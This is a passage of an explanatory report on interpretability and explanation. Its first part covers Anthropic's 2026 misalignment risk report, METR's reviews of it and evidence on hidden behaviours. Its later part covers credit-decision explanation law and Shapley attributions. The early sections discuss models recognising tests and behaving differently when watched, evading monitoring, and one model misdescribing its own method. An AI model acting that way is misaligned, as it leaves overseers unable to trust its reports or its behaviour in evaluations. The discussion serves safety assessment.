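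For such work, neurons are useful but not clearly better than older tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This resembles the DeepMind result for sparse autoencoders, except that neurons need no extra training. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

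### Releasing a model that nobody fully understands

Finding a hidden behaviour is easier than showing that there isn't one. Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B remain unexplained, which is between 65,000 and 131,000 poles. A harmful behaviour could depend on just a few of them, or on an unusual combination of neurons that all have sensible labels. Companies that release language models therefore have to rely on other evidence to rule out hidden harmful behaviour.

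Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what that evidence looks like. One of its main questions is whether the company's models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and whether this could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that

- its models probably lack strong abilities to act undetected,
- the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do great harm,
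- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely, and
- monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm that remained.

To support its claim about unnoticed misalignment, the company cites its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to make models misbehave, how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It concludes that the risk is low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company rated the risk "very low" in its previous report.

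METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that Anthropic is right about the level of risk. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training. But they call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

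A calculation with invented numbers shows why the reason for the low rating matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.05%. If a later model has the same chances of misalignment and safeguard failure, but a 50% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 2.5%. That is 50 times as high, even though people's understanding of the model has not got worse.

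Jurkovic and colleagues had limited evidence themselves, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions during that process. Some examples that appear only in the internal version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

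A language model might behave well in a test because it has detected signs that it is being tested, whereas a sepsis alarm applies the same formula in tests and in use. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model might have recognised tests, which could have weakened the company's assessment. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. Examining a model's internal activity may help, because researchers can check whether it represents the situation as a test even if its output never mentions this.

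The argument from limited capabilities also has to be made again for every model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research. METR, which had access to extensive unpublished data for this review, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

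## Credit decisions: giving reasons for a complex model's output

US lenders can use a scoring model that nobody fully understands, but they have to give reasons to the people they refuse, and an opaque model doesn't provide any.

### What lenders must tell the people they refuse

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. Those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Saying that the applicant fell short of the minimum score isn't enough. The lender doesn't have to publish its model or explain why a factor counts against people. The regulation's official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

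The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, applied it to machine learning in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) concerns lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a decision accurately. The agency said that a lender can't excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In the other circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on the agency's own sample form if it doesn't describe the real one. A law firm's commentary, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), accused the agency of "overt suspicion" towards AI.

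The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, along with other guidance documents that brought the day's total to 67, according to the CFPB's *Regulations and policy*. The circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, so the duty to give reasons remains. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, and its summary of the changes doesn't mention refusal notices. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the agency restated the old position in a new circular that May. Hosie, Johnson and Yarows (2026) don't mention the new circular in their roundup of that month's news, *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month*, but the duty would be the same with or without it.

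In 2026 bank regulators narrowed their separate guidance on how banks should manage their models, so that it no longer covers generative AI, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Troutman Pepper Locke Weekly Consumer Financial Services Newsletter* (2026). A bank that used a language model to assess applicants would still owe them reasons. It would be unwise to ask the language model for those reasons, because its description of its own method can be wrong. Claude, for example, described the schoolbook method of addition after using a different one.

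European law gives people a right to ask about automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer couldn't be expected to understand it. The court suggested that a company could instead explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

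The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers certain high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the right's start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

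### Dividing a score among its inputs

The usual way to get reasons from an opaque model is to calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, give the formula for an applicant's input j:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

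Here d is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs other than j, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. Suppose we reveal an applicant's details to the model one at a time. The Shapley value of income is the average change in the score when we reveal income, taken over every possible order. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

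Suppose a model gives a risk score of 10 to anyone who has both a high card balance and a recent missed payment, and 0 to everyone else. If the balance is considered first, the score stays at 0 until the missed payment is added, which raises it to 10. In the other order, adding the balance raises the score. Each input is therefore credited with the average of 0 and 10, which is 5.

Two other models give this applicant exactly the same Shapley values.

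| Model | Score with one condition | Score with both | Shapley values | Score after paying off the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both conditions | 0 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 |
| Adds 5 for each condition | 5 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| Needs either condition | 10 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 10 |

If the lender refuses anyone who scores 5 or more, paying off the balance would get the applicant a loan under the first model and make no difference under the others. The Shapley values are correct in all three cases, but the applicant can't use them to decide what to do.

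The calculation also becomes enormous as inputs are added. Schwartz and colleagues' data had 87 inputs, which can form about 1.5 × 10²⁶ sets. SHAP, the most popular software for the task, therefore uses approximations or a much faster method that works only for decision trees.

### How the comparison changes the reason

A model usually can't run with inputs missing, so the details not yet revealed need stand-in values. The equal split above takes them from someone with a low balance and no missed payment. If they came instead from someone who also has a high balance but has never missed a payment, the applicant would differ only in the missed payment, which would get all 10 points.

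Lenders can also compare an applicant with the whole population. Suppose 80% of people have a high balance, 10% have a recent missed payment, and the two are unrelated. The average score is then 0.8. Knowing only about the applicant's balance raises the expected score to 1, while knowing only about the missed payment raises it to 8. The Shapley values are

- balance: ½ × [(1 − 0.8) + (10 − 8)] = 1.1
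- missed payment: ½ × [(8 − 0.8) + (10 − 1)] = 8.1

Neither the model nor the applicant has changed, but the balance has gone from an equal reason to a minor one.

US rules leave this choice to the lender. The commentary on Regulation B describes two methods and allows others. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. Suppose a simple scorecard gives an applicant 30 points for balances and 20 for length of credit history. People who only just pass average 42 and 38, so the applicant's biggest shortfall is in length of history. All applicants average 50 and 35, which makes the biggest shortfall balances. The two methods give different main reasons even though the scorecard is completely readable, so opacity isn't the cause.

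Correlated inputs cause further trouble, because different versions of the Shapley method divide the credit differently. A model might give 10 points for a high balance and ignore how many cards a person has. Half of all applicants have a high balance, and the same half have many cards. One version of the method fills in each hidden input independently of the known ones. For an applicant with a high balance, it credits 5 points to the balance and none to the cards. Another version fills in whatever is likely given the known inputs. Since knowing about the cards reveals the balance, it credits 2.5 points to each.

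A notice based on likely values would therefore name a factor that the model never scored, which Regulation B forbids. Filling in each input independently of the others avoids this, but it means running the model on people who don't exist, such as someone with many cards and a low balance. Nobody can check whether the model's output for such people is sensible.

Schwartz and colleagues report that SHAP sometimes gives one of two correlated inputs a positive value and the other a negative one, and sometimes splits the credit between them. They recommend checking for correlations before relying on SHAP's rankings. When they replaced some lower-ranked correlated inputs with others, accuracy improved very slightly.

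### What attributions can't establish

Even with a single input and an agreed comparison, an attribution may not show how the score would respond to a change in that input. Suppose an applicant who earns $50,000 has an approval score 20 points higher than someone who earns $30,000. One model adds a point for every extra $1,000. Another adds 30 points between $30,000 and $45,000, then subtracts two for each further $1,000. The attribution to income is 20 points in both models, but a small pay rise would raise the applicant's score under the first and lower it under the second.

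Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024. Their result covers attribution methods, such as SHAP, that are complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline, and linear means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich family, such as neural networks, nobody can use these attributions alone to do reliably better than guessing at questions like whether a small rise in an input would raise the output.

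The theorem allows for any model in the family, including very strange ones. A lender that forces its model never to lower a score as income rises already knows the direction of the effect. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend an easy remedy, which is to change the input and run the model again. This shows directly how different data would have changed the result, which the EU court thought a company might explain. US notices must state which factors counted against the applicant, so an attribution is closer to what they require, provided the comparison is reasonable.

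Different attribution methods can also produce different reasons for the same applicant. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared several popular methods on data that included German loan applicants, and found that the methods often differed in which inputs they ranked as most important. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to resolve these differences and often just used a favourite method.

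Schwartz and colleagues ranked the inputs of three credit models, using a different measure of importance for each. Boosted trees and explainable boosting had the same top ten inputs in a different order, and logistic regression shared nine of them. This agreement is reassuring about which inputs generally matter, but two methods can agree on the overall ranking and still give many applicants different main reasons.

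### Lending with a readable model

A lender can avoid some of these problems by using an additive model, which reads a contribution for each input from that input's own curve and adds them up. Changing income from one value to another then moves the score by the same amount whatever the applicant's other details. The lender still has to choose what to compare the applicant with, but it doesn't have to decide how to divide the effect of a combination of inputs among them.

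In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build an opaque model of loan repayment and explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University submitted a readable model instead. It sorts 23 inputs into ten subscores and combines them into a final score. Rudin gives the results for about 10,000 applicants in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
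|---|---|---|
| Best opaque models | 73% | 0.80 |
| Duke's additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| IBM's six questions | 71.8% | 0.62 |

IBM won first prize and Duke won a separate recognition prize. Duke's lead over the opaque models is too small to mean much, because even a test on all 10,000 applicants would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points in accuracy. But a tie is enough to support Rudin's argument. IBM's much lower AUC shows how much predictive performance an extremely short model can lose. Even Duke's model was not fully interpretable, because one of the 23 inputs was an externally supplied risk summary.

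Schwartz and colleagues ran a newer test on loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. They trained their models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans made from then to the end of 2018, which is closer to real use than a random split. Explainable boosting had an AUC of 0.674, boosted trees 0.669 and logistic regression 0.665. They did not tune the models extensively, so these results don't show that the readable model is best. They consider it well established that boosted trees beat logistic regression in credit scoring, and cite an estimate that machine learning could cut banks' capital requirements by 12.4–17%. A lender may be able to get much of that benefit from an additive model such as explainable boosting.

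Krishnamoorthy's 2026 comparison also found that explainable boosting performed almost as well as boosted trees. Pretrained transformers now lead on other tabular data, but lenders would have to test whether that lead holds for credit. Repayment records cover only people who got a loan, so accuracy measured on those records doesn't show how well a model judges the people it would refuse.

The Lending Club models hardly improved when given more than the ten most important inputs. A shorter list makes reasons easier to give and errors less likely. Rudin calculates that if someone types in 137 items, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 75% chance of at least one mistake. At the same rate, the chance is 58% for 87 inputs and 10% for ten. An applicant who learns that a missed payment counted against them can also object if they never missed one.

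Terms for pairs of inputs make an additive model somewhat harder to explain. In Schwartz and colleagues' model, the term for income and loan size seemed to show that people with high salaries and small loans were more likely to default. A pair term only adjusts the separate curves for its two inputs, and both curves ran in the expected direction, so this result may not conflict with financial sense, although they thought it did. But the term would still be hard to explain on a notice. Including nine pair terms improved the model by at most 0.4% on any measure, so a lender could reasonably leave them out.

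### Whether the law asks for the impossible

Rao argues that no set of regulations can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. If nobody limits how complex models can be, some will be too complex for a person to understand. The complexity gap theorem implies that any explanation of such a model that is simple enough to understand will be wrong on some input, and Rao says that the error becomes significant as the model grows more complex.

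The last step doesn't follow. The bound Rao relies on is the smallest possible difference between a right output and a wrong one, and it doesn't grow with the model. If scores are whole numbers, the theorem guarantees an error of one point for one possible applicant, even if the model has a trillion parameters. If the output is "approve" or "refuse", one wrong answer counts as the largest possible error, even if the explanation is right about everyone else.

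Rao concludes that regulators must limit the complexity of models, accept some error in explanations, or give up on explanations that people can understand. Rao suggests that the AI Act and US bank guidance may contain contradictory demands of this kind. The conclusion may be good advice for a regulator who wants a short substitute for an entire model. But credit law requires the reasons for one decision, and Rao defines an explanation as a function that imitates the model over a range of inputs. For a single refused applicant, the simplest function with no error always returns "refuse", which doesn't explain the decision.

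A lender can give the reasons that the laws require, however complex its model is. A useful reason might be "we would have approved you if you had not missed a payment in March". This is short and exactly true, and the lender can check it by running the model again without the missed payment.

The harder problem is that too many such statements may be true. In the model that requires both conditions for a refusal, the applicant could have got the loan with a lower balance or without the missed payment. With 87 inputs, a lender could look at 87 single changes and 3,741 pairs of changes. At present, the lender largely decides which reasons are the principal ones, and it might prefer those least likely to cause a complaint. Regulators could reduce this freedom by requiring lenders to fix their method and comparison group in advance. Rao's proposal that rules should specify the purpose of an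 explanation would also help.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that whether an explanation is adequate depends on who receives it and what they want to do with it. A few accurate reasons can be enough for an applicant who wants to correct an error or qualify next time. Lazar is more concerned with what powerful institutions owe the whole community. When these institutions use computer systems to govern people, reasonably competent members of the public must be able to determine whether they are governing legitimately. Lazar counts credit decisions among the ways companies exercise power through AI, though whether a lender governs its applicants is debatable.

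The reasons a lender gives individual applicants are a poor guide to whether it treats groups fairly. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 10% from another, and truthfully tells everyone it refuses that their credit history is too short. Nobody could discover the difference in refusal rates from their own notice. An investigator would need records of many applicants to find it, and access to the model or the data to find out whether another model would predict as well with a smaller difference.

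US lenders now have less reason to check whether their models produce discriminatory results, because the April 2026 amendments removed the "effects test". Under that test, a practice could count as discrimination because of its results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In October, two organisations that work on civil rights and community development sued to challenge the amendments, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.
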